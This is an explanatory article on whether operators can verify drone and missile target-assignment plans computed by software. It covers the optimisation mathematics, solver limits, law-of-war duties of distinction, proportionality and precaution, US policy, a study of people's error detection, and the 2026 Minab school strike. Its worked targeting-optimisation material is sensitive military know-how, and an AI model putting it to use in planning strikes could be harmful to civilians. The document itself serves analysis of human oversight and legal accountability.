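# Can operators verify target-assignment plans computed by software?

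## What a target-assignment plan is and why it is hard to compute

A target-assignment plan is a list in which each line pairs one vehicle or weapon (a drone, a missile, an interceptor) with one target, and adds a time if timing matters. The planner is the software that computes the list. The operator is the person who reviews the list and then approves, changes or rejects it.

Researchers began working on the mathematics of target assignment in the 1950s, long before today's drones. They had missiles in mind and called it the weapon-target assignment problem. It belongs to operations research, the study of how to divide scarce resources by calculation. A few features of this problem largely determine what an operator can and cannot check in a plan.

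### The standard model

In the simplest version the planner has all its data at the start and all the weapons go at once. Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues (2003), in *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the Weapon Target Assignment Problem*, give the usual formula. With $m$ types of weapon and $n$ targets, the planner looks for the plan that makes this sum as small as possible:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} V_j \prod_{i=1}^{m} (1-p_{ij})^{x_{ij}}$$

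$V_j$ is the value of target $j$, a number someone has chosen to express how much destroying it matters. $p_{ij}$ is the probability that a single weapon of type $i$ destroys target $j$, so $1-p_{ij}$ is the chance that the target survives that weapon. $x_{ij}$ is the number of weapons of type $i$ that the plan sends to target $j$, which must be a whole number. $\prod$ multiplies the survival chances for all the weapons sent to one target, and $\sum$ adds up the results over the targets. The total is the expected surviving value, which is the average value that would remain if the same attack were repeated many times.

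An objective function is a formula a planner uses to score plans. Hard constraints are conditions a plan must not break. The model's one built-in constraint is that a plan cannot use more weapons of a type than there are. Real planners add others, such as limits on range or weapon type, or areas closed to strikes. A plan is feasible if it breaks none of the hard constraints given to the planner. A feasible plan is optimal if no other feasible plan has a better score.

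The multiplication produces diminishing returns. If a target is worth 100 and each drone succeeds with probability 0.5, the first drone reduces the target's expected surviving value to 50, a gain of 50. The second reduces it to 25, a gain of 25, and the third gains only 12.5. A drone sent to an untouched target worth 40 would gain 20, so the third drone should go there instead. The first difficulty in reading a plan line by line is therefore that whether one line makes sense depends on the others.

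Multiplying the survival chances is correct only if the drones succeed or fail independently. Hosein and Athans (1990) state this assumption for their model in *Preferential Defense Strategies. Part I*. If one jammer would bring down every drone, or if all of them carry the same wrong coordinates, two drones that each have a 50 per cent chance of destroying the target leave it a 50 per cent chance of survival, not the 25 per cent the formula gives.

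Planners differ in what they add to the formula. Norkin's *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026) subtracts the cost of the weapons from the damage they do. It also allows a limit on the chance that a particular target survives, because an average gives little information about a target that must be destroyed. At $p = 0.5$, a limit of 5 per cent requires five drones for that target.

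A more basic choice is whether to assign values to the missiles or to the towns they threaten. Suppose two towns each face two incoming missiles, any one of which would destroy its town, and the defence has two interceptors that never miss. If the missiles are given equal values, every plan that stops two of them scores the same. If the towns are given the values, the planner must send both interceptors to defend one town, since stopping one missile at each saves neither. Hosein and Athans call the second kind of plan a preferential defence. It requires knowing where each missile will land, and without that information the defence has to assign values to the missiles instead.

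### Counting the plans

In the example plan, an invented case, a planner assigns 20 drones among 10 targets. The drones differ in payload and starting point, so each has its own chance of success against each target. The plan has 20 lines and takes a minute to read. The planner computed it from 210 numbers: 10 target values and 200 success probabilities.

Each of the 20 drones can go to any of the 10 targets, which gives $10^{20}$ possible plans. A computer that scored a billion plans a second would need about 3,000 years to score them all. If the planner may also hold drones back, there are nearly seven times as many plans.

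A problem with a large number of possible solutions can still be easy to solve. There are about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ ways to pair 20 drones with 20 targets, one drone each, and checking them all at the same speed would take 77 years. Yet a standard method finds the best pairing in a number of steps on the order of $20^3$, or 8,000. The difficulty depends on whether the problem's structure lets a method safely skip nearly all the possibilities. No one has found such a structure in the general weapon-target problem.

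### What NP-hardness means

Computer scientists call the problem NP-hard. NP is a large class of yes-or-no problems in which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, including many scheduling, packing and routing problems. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for solving every problem in NP. No known method is fast on every large case of an NP-hard problem, but nobody has proved that such a method is impossible.

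Lloyd and Witsenhausen showed in 1986 that weapon-target assignment is NP-complete, as both Ahuja and colleagues and Hosein and Athans report. An NP-complete problem is both NP-hard and in NP. The term applies to the yes-or-no form of the problem, which asks whether any plan keeps the surviving value at or below a given limit.

A small example shows why the best plan is hard to find. Two targets are worth 144 each, and four drones can be sent against them. Either target survives drones 2, 3, 4 and 6 with probability 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/6 respectively, so sending a drone to a target divides the target's expected value by the drone's number. If drones 2 and 6 go to one target and drones 3 and 4 to the other, each target keeps 144/12 = 12, and the total is 24. If drones 2 and 4 go together, the total is 18 + 8 = 26. No division of the drones gets below 24, and a plan reaches 24 only if the numbers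 on each side multiply to exactly 12. Finding the best plan therefore means finding which of the given numbers multiply to a given product. This is easy with four small numbers, but with many large ones it is a known NP-complete problem called subset product. The proof on the web page *Weapon-target assignment problem* works this way, with two extra weapons to make it fit any product.

In that construction, the two targets are identical, and each drone is equally effective against either. The problem is hard to solve only because the drones differ from one another.

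NP-completeness does not prove that the computing time of every optimal method grows exponentially with the size of the problem, although Hosein and Athans describe it that way. Researchers used to assume such growth for 3-SAT, a basic problem of logic, and called the assumption the Exponential Time Hypothesis. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that the hypothesis is false, as Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) reported within days in *Computational Complexity*. This has no practical benefit for planners, because the new algorithm is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, according to Szeider in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, and no computer could store a larger input.

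NP-hardness is about solving every large case, so a particular case may still be quite manageable. In 2003 Ahuja and colleagues tested their methods on random problems the size of the example plan, with 20 weapons and 10 targets. Three of their four exact methods found the best plan and proved it was the best in 1.3 to 7.3 seconds on a desktop computer of the time. Solvers have since become much faster. In *Solving Large‐Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch‐Price‐And‐Cut*, Bertsimas and Paskov report solving large problems in seconds. The 3,000 years is the time needed to try every possible plan, which no competent planner does.

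### Two easy cases

Two restrictions make the problem easy at any size.

One way to simplify the problem is to send at most one weapon to each target. The score is then a sum of one number for each weapon-target pair chosen, with no survival chances to multiply, as Norkin shows algebraically. The Hungarian method can then find the exact optimum in time that grows with the cube of the number of weapons or targets. Its main drawback, according to *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025), a paper on planners driven by language models, is that it needs the full table of costs in one place or in identical copies on every interceptor.

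Designers sometimes simplify a harder problem into one-to-one assignment. The planner in *Game-Theoretic Drone Swarm Defense* (2026) may send several defending drones at one attacker. It splits each attacker into virtual slots, gives each further slot a smaller reward, and uses a solver to assign defenders to slots one-to-one. The reward for a slot is the same whichever defender fills it, whereas in the standard formula it would depend on the defenders. After a drone with $p = 0.9$, a target worth 100 has only 10 left to gain, but after a drone with $p = 0.5$ it has 50. The simplification is reasonable, especially as the paper treats the assignment as an initial guess. But "optimal" then means optimal under the simplified objective function, and an operator who sees the word on a screen would want to know that.

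The other easy case is identical weapons, where the success probability may differ between targets but not between weapons assigned to the same target. A greedy rule then gives an optimal plan by assigning each weapon in turn to the target where it most reduces the expected surviving value. Ahuja and colleagues cite *On Optimum Target Assignments* (denBroeder, Ellison and Emerling, 1959) for this case, and the rule goes back to that paper. A few years later, the abstract of *An Optimum Allocation of Different Weapons to a Target Complex* treated the problem with one type of weapon as solved and went on to mixed types.

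Hosein and Athans prove a more general version by induction. The idea is that each additional drone sent to a target adds a smaller gain than the last, and because the drones are identical, the gain does not depend on which one is sent. The greedy rule therefore picks the 20 largest gains across all targets, and no assignment of 20 drones can gain more.

The guarantee holds only if, for each target, every drone has the same chance against it. Drones of the same model may not meet this condition, because some may start further away or carry less charge. People can easily misremember the condition as requiring identical targets, but the example of two equal targets worth 144 shows that this does not help.

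### How planners search

In harder cases, the greedy rule still works as a heuristic, a quick method that usually finds a good plan but does not guarantee the best one. The table gives the success probabilities for an example with two drones and two targets that shows how the rule can fail.

| | Target A, worth 100 | Target B, worth 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Drone 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Drone 2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

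The largest possible gain is 90, so the greedy rule sends drone 1 to target A. Drone 2 can then gain 8 at A or 10 at B, so it goes to B. This plan leaves 10 + 90 = 100 of the original 200. Sending drone 1 to B and drone 2 to A leaves only 20 + 20 = 40, because drone 1 works well against either target and drone 2 works well only against A.

Local search tries to repair such mistakes. It starts from a complete plan, makes a small change, keeps the change if the score improves, and stops when no permitted change helps. The result depends heavily on which changes are permitted. From the greedy plan above, which leaves 100, moving drone 2 to A leaves 102 and moving drone 1 to B leaves 118, so a search that moves one drone at a time would stop at the greedy plan. A search that also tries swaps would immediately find the plan that leaves 40. The version that Ahuja and colleagues built exchanges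 weapons around chains of up to eight targets. On one of their test problems, with 40 weapons and 10 targets, the starting plan was 1.79 per cent worse than the optimum, and the exchanges reached the optimum. Because the real data are classified, they drew their test data at random, with every success probability between 0.6 and 0.9, so their tests could not include a chance as low as drone 2's 0.1 against target B.

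Exact methods are guaranteed to find the best plan under the objective function if they finish. The usual one is branch and bound, in which the planner divides all possible plans into groups by fixing one decision, such as whether drone 1 goes to target A. For each group it computes a bound, a proved limit on how well any plan in the group could score. If that limit is no better than the score of a plan it has already found, the planner discards the group without examining the individual plans. It then divides the remaining groups further.

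One way to get a bound is to assume that every drone is as good against each target as the best drone is. This is the easy case of identical drones, and the greedy rule then gives a surviving value that no real plan can go below. In the two-drone case, both drones would have chances of 0.9 at A and 0.8 at B, which gives a bound of 30. The best real plan leaves 40. Tighter bounds take longer to compute but let the planner discard more plans.

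When time is short, planners have often settled for heuristics. *Algorithm Suite for SDI MidCourse Weapons Allocation* (1987), written at Bell Labs for the American missile-defence programme, gives the NP-completeness result as its reason for using them. Every method gives the operator the same sort of list, so the operator can't tell from the list whether a greedy rule or an exact solver produced it.

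### Central and distributed planning

A central planner collects all the data in one place, computes one plan and sends each drone its orders. This makes review easier, because the plan and the numbers it is based on are in one place before any drone moves. But an enemy can disrupt all the planning by disabling the planner, which also depends on radio links that may fail.

The alternative is for the drones to divide the targets among themselves. *Distributed Marginal Return* (Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for this with no central node. All the drone platforms start with the same list of targets and their values, but each holds data only on its own weapons. In every round, each platform calculates how much the overall score would improve if one of its weapons took a new target and no other weapon changed. It does this for each of its weapons, and the results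 are its bids. The platforms relay all the bids to one another, sort them from largest to smallest, accept the largest, and discard every other bid that involves the same weapon or affects any of the same targets. They then repeat this with the largest remaining bid until none are left. The paper proves that the gains from bids accepted in the same round add up, since no two of them affect the same target. The process ends after a set number of rounds, or when no single reassignment would improve the score.

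That stopping point is the weak one from the two-drone case. Applying the published rules by hand to those numbers, with weapon costs set to zero, assigns drone 1 to A and drone 2 to B in the first round and produces no further bids. The resulting plan leaves 100 when 40 was possible. That case was built to cause trouble, and the procedure does well on random problems. Across 100 small ones, its median score nearly matched the optimum within one or two rounds. But those problems had at most five targets and nine weapons, because Mammadov and colleagues found the optimum by trying every plan. On larger problems, they could compare their procedure only with two other distributed methods, and it beat both.

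In this procedure, each platform keeps a copy of all the assignments accepted so far, so by the end every platform has the complete plan, which an operator could review. The bids would also be useful to a reviewer. First-round bids include the success probability for every weapon-target pair whose expected gain exceeds its cost, so a recording of them would contain most of the table that a central planner starts from.

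The published procedure runs from bids to final assignments with no step for a person to approve the plan. Its designers want as little radio traffic as possible, since transmissions can give away a drone's position, and a report to a distant operator adds to the traffic. The drones' copies of the plan also may not always match. Each drone has to wait for bids from all the others before it updates its copy, yet the design assumes that it has no record of how many others there are. If one set of bids goes missing unnoticed, drones may act on different lists, and a reviewer who saw only one copy would not know what all the drones had been assigned to do.

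In a looser design, each drone could pick a target from what its own sensors detect and store nothing about the other drones. No complete plan would then exist, so an operator could approve the rules for choosing targets, or the area and the kinds of target, but not an assignment.

### What an operator accepts by approving a plan

Where there is a plan to approve, approving it means accepting four claims, whether or not anyone spells them out.

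The plan is allowed. It is feasible under the constraints given to the planner, and those were the right constraints to give.

The plan with the lowest total may not serve the commander's priorities. The planner uses only the values $V_j$, so it can leave an important target almost untouched if sending drones to other targets lowers the total more.

It is close to the best available. The two-drone case shows that a plan can be feasible and look sensible line by line, yet still leave two and a half times as much standing as the best plan.

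A good plan also needs a model that fits the world, which means that the probabilities are roughly right, the drones fail independently, and the formula leaves out nothing that matters. Hosein and Athans tested part of this on a defence of 10 assets with 200 interceptors against 100 missiles. Small changes in the interceptors' success probability could change how many assets were worth defending, but changes in the missiles' chance of destroying what they hit did not change the best strategy.

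## What the person who approves a plan answers for

The standard formula has no term for civilians. If two targets have the same value and a drone has the same chance of destroying each, the planner gives them the same score, even if one is in open desert and the other is next to a school. A designer can add no-strike areas or a penalty for civilian harm, but under the law of armed conflict, people remain responsible for the attack.

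The main written rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and applies to wars between states. Article 49 defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, in offence or in defence, so a plan is not exempt just because it is defensive.

### What the treaty requires

Distinction is the duty to attack only military objectives. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. An object can stop meeting either condition. For example, a warehouse full of shells may become a civilian object again once the army has moved out, even if the planner's database still lists it as a military objective.

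Even an attack on a genuine military objective must be proportionate. Article 51 prohibits an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The treaty gives no formula for weighing one against the other. An attack is judged by what could be expected beforehand. In the Galić case of 2003, the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, would have expected. So an operator may lawfully approve a strike that then kills people nobody had reason to expect there, but not knowing about them is a poor defence if a reasonable check would have found them.

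Article 57 also requires those who plan or decide on an attack to take precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify that the targets are military objectives, and take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that it would be unlawful.

A precaution is "feasible" here if it is practically possible in the circumstances, which is different from the word's meaning in optimisation. *Precautions in attack*, a summary from the International Committee of the Red Cross, lists factors including the safety of the attacker's own forces, the availability of alternatives, and the need to keep certain weapons for later targets that are more important or more dangerous for civilians. The last factor matters for target assignment because a plan that uses up the few precise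 drones on isolated targets may leave only heavy ones for a later target in a town.

It is less clear how much of this falls on a junior operator. Some states declared that certain precautions concern only commanders above a given level. A speaker at a Sanremo roundtable saw no reason to read the treaty that way (International Institute of Humanitarian Law, 2021). The speaker said the duty belongs to whoever has the authority and practical capability to take the precaution, and that it usually continues until the attack and sometimes during it. An operator who can only accept or reject a list has the authority to stop the attack but little capability to improve it.

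### When another target would do

Article 57(3) applies when an attacker can choose between several military objectives that offer a similar military advantage. The attacker must select the one that can be attacked with the least expected danger to civilian lives and property.

Suppose an enemy airfield gets its fuel through a depot on the edge of a town and over a rail bridge in open country, and losing either would stop deliveries for about a week. The commander's staff have given the depot a value of 60 and the bridge 58. One drone is left, with a 0.8 chance of success against either. The expected gain is 48 for the depot and 46.4 for the bridge, so the software assigns the drone to the depot, which is the optimal choice under its objective function. But a fire at the depot would endanger people in the nearest streets, and nobody is near the bridge. If the two military advantages count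 as similar, Article 57(3) requires choosing the bridge over the depot.

The treaty does not define "similar", but the word must allow some difference, or the drafters would have written "equal". The gap here is 1.6 points, and it comes entirely from two values that someone typed in. The staff could hardly claim to know those values to within 3 per cent, yet an exact solver will still act on a gap that small.

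The operator sees only a line that pairs the drone with the depot. The bridge does not appear because the plan does not use it. Reading the line more carefully would not help, since the legally important fact is about the bridge.

Article 57(3) does not apply if the commander needs both the depot and the bridge destroyed. It also refers to selecting an objective, so applying it to a choice between whole sets of targets stretches the wording slightly. Where two plans attack the same targets with different drones, the relevant duty is the one on choosing weapons and methods. If a drone with a small warhead and a drone with a large one have equal chances of success against each of two targets, swapping them leaves the planner's score unchanged but could greatly change the danger to people in the apartment block beside one of the targets.

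### Which states the rules bind

More than 170 states have joined Additional Protocol I, among them Russia, Ukraine, China and nearly all of NATO. The United States signed it but never ratified it. Israel, India, Pakistan, Iran and Turkey have not joined either.

States outside the treaty still have to follow customary law, which binds states because they generally observe it as law. Rule 15 of the ICRC's study of customary law sets out the general duty of precaution, as Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation, notes in its guide to the subject. Rule 21 repeats Article 57(3) almost word for word.

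The United States accepts proportionality and feasible precautions as binding, but it reads the rule on choosing between targets more narrowly. In a January 1991 letter quoted in the ICRC study, the Department of the Army wrote that the rule is not an absolute obligation. In its view, an attacker follows the rule where possible, subject to accomplishing the mission and to allowable risk, and may conclude that the targets cannot be compared. This leaves an American commander wide discretion. It is less clear that it excuses a commander who never tries to compare targets, particularly when planning software could compare the depot and the bridge in a fraction of a second.

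### One strike or the whole attack

Lawyers disagree about whether to judge proportionality for an attack as a whole or for each part of it. On joining the treaty, Britain, Germany, Italy and several other states declared that the military advantage means the advantage from the attack considered as a whole, not from isolated parts of it. The United States takes the same view. This makes sense because destroying a radar may achieve little by itself but a great deal if it lets nineteen other drones through. Critics worry that if the attack is defined broadly enough, its overall advantage can excuse almost any part of it. The requirement that the advantage be "concrete and direct" limits this somewhat, because it excludes vague hopes about the course of the war.

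The declarations mention only advantage, but if the advantage of the whole attack counts, consistency requires counting the civilian harm of the whole attack too.

Because of diminishing returns, it can matter whether a reviewer judges drones separately or together, even for a single target. In the earlier example of a target worth 100, the first drone gains 50 and a fourth would gain only 6.25. If all four carry the same warhead, the fourth adds about as much danger to people nearby as the first. A reviewer who judges each drone separately might well refuse the fourth, while one who judges all four together may find the plan acceptable because it gains 93.75 for about four times the danger of one drone.

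Courts have not settled whether many lawful strikes can add up to an unlawful campaign. In its 2000 Kupreškić judgment, the Yugoslavia tribunal suggested that repeated attacks of doubtful legality might together break the law. A few months later, a committee advising the tribunal's prosecutor on NATO's 1999 bombing replied that an accumulation of lawful attacks is not in itself a crime.

It is unsettled what counts as one attack in a computed plan. Twenty drones launched together against one air-defence network probably do, but strikes on ten unrelated targets in different districts probably don't, even if a planner processed them in one run. Article 51 also forbids bombardment that treats clearly separate military objectives in a town as a single objective. Given this uncertainty, a careful reviewer has to consider both the risk of each strike and the total risk, which a list of pairings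 doesn't include.

The table shows what each duty requires the operator to know and whether checking the plan line by line is enough.

| Duty | What the operator has to know | Can the check go line by line? |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | What the target is now, and how good the evidence is | Yes |
| Proportionality | Expected civilian harm and expected advantage | Only if each line is a separate attack |
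| Choice of weapons and methods | Which other drones, times or approaches would reduce the harm | No, because a drone moved to one target is lost to another |
| Article 57(3) | Which other targets would give a similar advantage | No, because those targets may not be in the plan |
| Cancelling or suspending | What has changed since approval | Mostly, but stopping one strike can change the case for others |

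### American policy and the UN talks

American policy on the human role is in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The January 2023 version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". People who authorise or operate the weapons must also do so with appropriate care. The directive does not clearly define "appropriate", as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out.

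A Pentagon official told NOTUS for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive a human operator has always been in the loop. The directive's published text does not require a person to approve each target. It defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected, and such weapons can avoid the senior review that autonomous ones need. Drones that fly to the targets on an approved list seem to fit this definition if approving a computed list counts as selecting its targets. That is doubtful if the operator had only a minute and no way to question the list.

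The directive covers only weapon systems, so it may not apply to the planner itself. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues for closing this gap by treating the software that links detection to strike as a weapon system in its own right.

The wording may change soon. On 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered an update by 3 September and a review every year after that. No new text appears to have been published by early December, so the 2023 wording seems to stand. The Senate Armed Services Committee has also approved a draft law that would spell out more of what human judgment involves. According to the Arms Control Association, it would require systems to let operators supervise and intervene, and to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. Such records would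 help a reviewer only if they arrived before the strike.

International rules are further off, and the talks on them do not yet add to what an operator must check. Talks in Geneva under the UN convention on certain conventional weapons ended on 21 November 2026 with a pledge to develop rules on autonomous weapons within two years. Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules, that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and that the agreement leaves open whether the rules will be binding. The convention works by consensus among 128 states, so any one of them can block a text.

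### Vouching for each strike

People who accept all these duties can still disagree about how much of a plan the operator must verify. On the narrowest view, the operator must vouch for each strike but need not care whether the plan is optimal.

There are good reasons to hold the person who approves a plan responsible for whether it is lawful and workable, but not for whether it is the best plan available. No rule of war requires an efficient attack, and a commander who uses six drones where four would do has usually wasted two drones and broken no law. Commanders approved workable plans for centuries without knowing whether better ones existed. This view also gives operators a task they can finish, which is to check each target, the evidence for it and the people nearby. It keeps responsibility for lawful use with the operator and the chain of command, where the official who spoke to NOTUS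 placed it, rather than with the software.

The law does not require a plan to be optimal, but the alternatives still matter because two of the duties involve comparing options. The depot strike might pass every test when assessed on its own, since the depot is a military objective and the expected harm may not be excessive. It would still be the wrong target if the bridge offered a similar advantage. Someone can notice this without proving the plan optimal, but they have to look at options outside the plan. The advantage of each line also depends on the other lines, as the fourth drone shows.

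### Seeing the alternatives

Others start from the allocation itself, which determines which neighbourhoods are next to an explosion and which threats remain. In the missile-defence example, two interceptors can save only one of two towns. Neither of the two lines on the list looks controversial, but by approving them the operator leaves one town undefended. On this view, the approval is hollow if the operator never saw the plan that would save the other town, because the operator agreed to the outcome without making a choice. Article 57(3) gives this argument legal force for strikes, and the ICRC's factors for feasible precautions expressly include alternatives.

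Critics can answer that the example plan has $10^{20}$ alternatives and an operator can look at perhaps three, so whoever picks the three largely controls the decision. A planner could show its top-ranked plan beside two obviously worse ones, and the operator would feel consulted without having learned anything. In missile defence there may be no time for even one comparison. The law also requires less than the argument suggests. Attackers must reduce danger to civilians but need not spread that danger fairly. Article 57 gives no guidance on which of its own towns a defender should save.

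These objections count against showing alternatives at random, but they are weaker against a specific request, such as for the plan with the lowest expected civilian harm among those that score within 5 per cent of the best. In the depot case, that request would bring up the bridge as an alternative. Whether software can answer it reliably for 20 drones depends on the search method, but it is the right request to make, and if a plan arrives without an answer to it, part of Article 57 has not been checked.

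### Moving the judgment upstream

A third camp would put the human effort in before a plan exists. People choose the target values, the no-strike areas and the limits on acceptable harm, and they decide when the planner has passed enough tests. Those decisions largely determine the 20 lines that the reviewer later sees. Testers can also run a planner on thousands of cases and find faults that no reviewer would catch in a minute. American policy leans this way. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the United States argued that human judgment over force requires broader involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but not manual control of it. Where drones divide targets among themselves and no complete plan exists, people may only be able to exercise judgment beforehand.

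But limits set in advance can't reflect what people learn later. A market may open beside a target an hour after the staff set the target's value. The duty to cancel applies at that moment, so someone who can stop the strike has to be watching.

The approach also depends on the testing taking place. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covers a congressional watchdog report in which officials acknowledge that Pentagon AI projects do not always closely follow the department's own guidelines. The Senate draft would make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for showing that these systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts. The Arms Control Association notes that this year's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. An operator who relies on upstream testing therefore needs to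 know which tests the planner passed and whether they covered plans like the one on the screen.

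## Checking the input data and the hard constraints

A planner that has passed every test can still send a drone to the wrong building if someone gives it the wrong coordinates. It needs a target list with each target's identity and location, the status of each vehicle, capability tables with the range and warhead of each model, the target values and the success probabilities. The 210 numbers behind the example plan cover only the values and the probabilities.

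The two-drone case shows how a correct calculation can give a bad plan. Drone 2 has a 0.8 chance against target A and only 0.1 against target B. Suppose a clerk enters 0.8 for both targets. An exact solver then assigns drone 1 to A and drone 2 to B, reports an expected surviving value of 30, and correctly proves that no plan does better on those numbers. With the correct probability, this plan leaves an expected value of 100, when 40 was possible. The error also sends drone 1 to the wrong target, although every number for drone 1 is right.

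### Which inputs an operator can check

To catch an error in the planner's database, the operator needs a source that does not rely on that database. Two screens that draw on the same database will match even when it is wrong.

| Input | Possible independent source | What the comparison can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Target list | Recent images, public maps and listings, lists of protected sites | Who is inside, and changes since the last image |
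| Vehicle status | Signals from the drone, a count by the ground crew | A faulty sensor, or a change after the report |
| Capability tables | Test records, the manufacturer's data | Performance in cold, wind or jamming |
| Target values | The commander's written priorities | Whether 60 is a better number than 58 |
| Success probabilities | Results of earlier strikes and trials | Small errors, and new enemy defences |

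Vehicle status is probably the easiest to check, since someone can walk over and look at the drone. Target values have no true figure to check against, so an operator can see whether they rank the targets as the commander does, but not whether the gaps between the values are right.

Each success probability has a true value, but estimating it accurately takes a lot of data. If a drone model has succeeded in 10 of 20 comparable strikes, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its success probability runs from about 0.3 to 0.7. Narrowing that to within 0.05 either way would take nearly 400 strikes, and the enemy would probably have changed its defences by then. The example plan uses 200 such probabilities, most of which its staff would have to derive from a formula or from judgment. A reviewer can therefore ask where a number came from but can seldom show that 0.8 should have been 0.7.

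Software can catch cruder mistakes, such as a probability above 1, a land target with coordinates at sea, or a battery reading from two days ago. The copied 0.8 would pass all these checks. Comparing the table with its previous version would expose it, because a jump from 0.1 to 0.8 needs an explanation.

### How well people find wrong data

Schneider, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *CE-MRS*, tested whether people can spot errors in the data behind a plan. They recruited 22 people at an American university and gave each six simulated rescue operations. In each operation, a planner had assigned a dump truck, two fire engines and an ambulance to seven tasks, such as clearing debris and rescuing people, and worked out a schedule and routes.

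Two of the six scenarios were sound. In each of the other four, the experimenters had put five errors into the data, for instance in a vehicle's speed, its equipment or a task's requirements. After a tutorial, a short test and two practice rounds, participants judged whether each plan was correct.

The participants did little better than if they had called every plan wrong without looking at it. The two groups of 11 made 66 judgments each and got 46 (69.7 per cent) and 51 (77.3 per cent) right, whereas calling every plan wrong would have got 44 right. Schneider and colleagues report only overall accuracy, so their figures do not show how many mistakes were missed errors and how many were false alarms.

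Participants who suspected an error could then ask why a certain vehicle did not have a certain task. The software built the alternative plan and compared it with the original. One group used an older method, CMAoE, which showed a table of the time differences. The other used CE-MRS, which also showed the relevant capabilities and requirements. People corrected 62.7 per cent of the errors with CE-MRS, against 29.5 per cent with CMAoE, and made fewer changes to data that were already right (1.33 on average, against 5.24).

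Better explanations did not help participants judge when they had finished correcting the data. At least one error remained at the end of 75 per cent of the scenarios with CE-MRS and all of those with CMAoE. Participants' final verdicts on whether the data were correct were right only 18.2 per cent of the time with CE-MRS and 22.7 per cent with CMAoE. Since every CMAoE scenario ended with an error, participants who gave a wrong verdict in that group must have said that faulty data were correct. Perhaps people who have fixed two errors feel that they have finished.

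The numbers of vehicles and tasks came from a pilot study, which found that four vehicles and seven tasks already took significant effort. Each vehicle had five values and each task had four requirements, for a total of 48 values, not counting the order of the tasks. The example plan has more than four times as many, not counting positions and ranges. The comparison is rough because Schneider's participants also had to think about schedules and routes, and because they were not trained officers. A military reviewer who knows the equipment might notice a wrong speed at once. But two-thirds of the participants' scenarios contained errors, and someone who reviews plans that are nearly always sound has less reason to keep looking.

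### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. In March, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) had reported at least 175 dead.

The building was clearly a school, and people outside the military could have found this out. A Reuters investigation, carried by The Business Standard as *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, showed that the school had a website. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, adds that it appeared in business listings and that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. The Pentagon had not released the findings of its inquiry by 26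 November, but O'Connor notes that officials have confirmed American involvement to several news organisations.

It is less certain why the school was still on a target list, because the explanations come from unnamed officials. The fullest account appeared in American media in September, and the Chinese broadcaster CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026) summarises it. The military had classified the site as a military facility years earlier. By 2018, commercial satellite images showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relies on the Los Angeles Times, gives the same account of the analyst's note.

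A more serious allegation is that senior officers knew the data were old. Three sources told CNN that repeated warnings to re-verify outdated intelligence went unheeded, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). A week later, CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence* (2026) cited three sources who said that leaders had delayed ordering the intelligence review that normally follows such a strike for months. Outsiders cannot confirm either claim without a published inquiry.

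AI was not necessarily the cause of the error. The American military used the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting platform, throughout the campaign. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was an unlikely cause and that human error was more probable. Albergotti's sources blamed the people who build target lists years in advance. The September reports, however, listed over-reliance on Maven as one factor, alongside flawed intelligence and old images. According to CCTV, some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent entries. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence.

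These accounts are more compatible than they appear in the argument over blame. The entry was apparently wrong long before Maven processed it, and relying on AI meant expecting the software to perform a check that its maker says it was never meant to perform.

Maven also does a form of target assignment. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March that Maven identified the unit best placed to strike a given target and proposed munitions, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. None of the reports describes an error in the pairing of missile and target at Minab. A check of range, weapon type and stock would presumably have found no problem, because all three can be correct even when the target is a school.

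The usual review before a strike may also have had a gap. Albergotti's sources say that people review such targets 24 to 48 hours beforehand and, if something looks odd, ask for software to compare new satellite images with old ones. Nobody has said publicly whether that happened here. But a reviewer who sees only one image of a site labeled as military has little reason to find it odd. It would make more sense to run the comparison on every target and show the reviewer what has changed.

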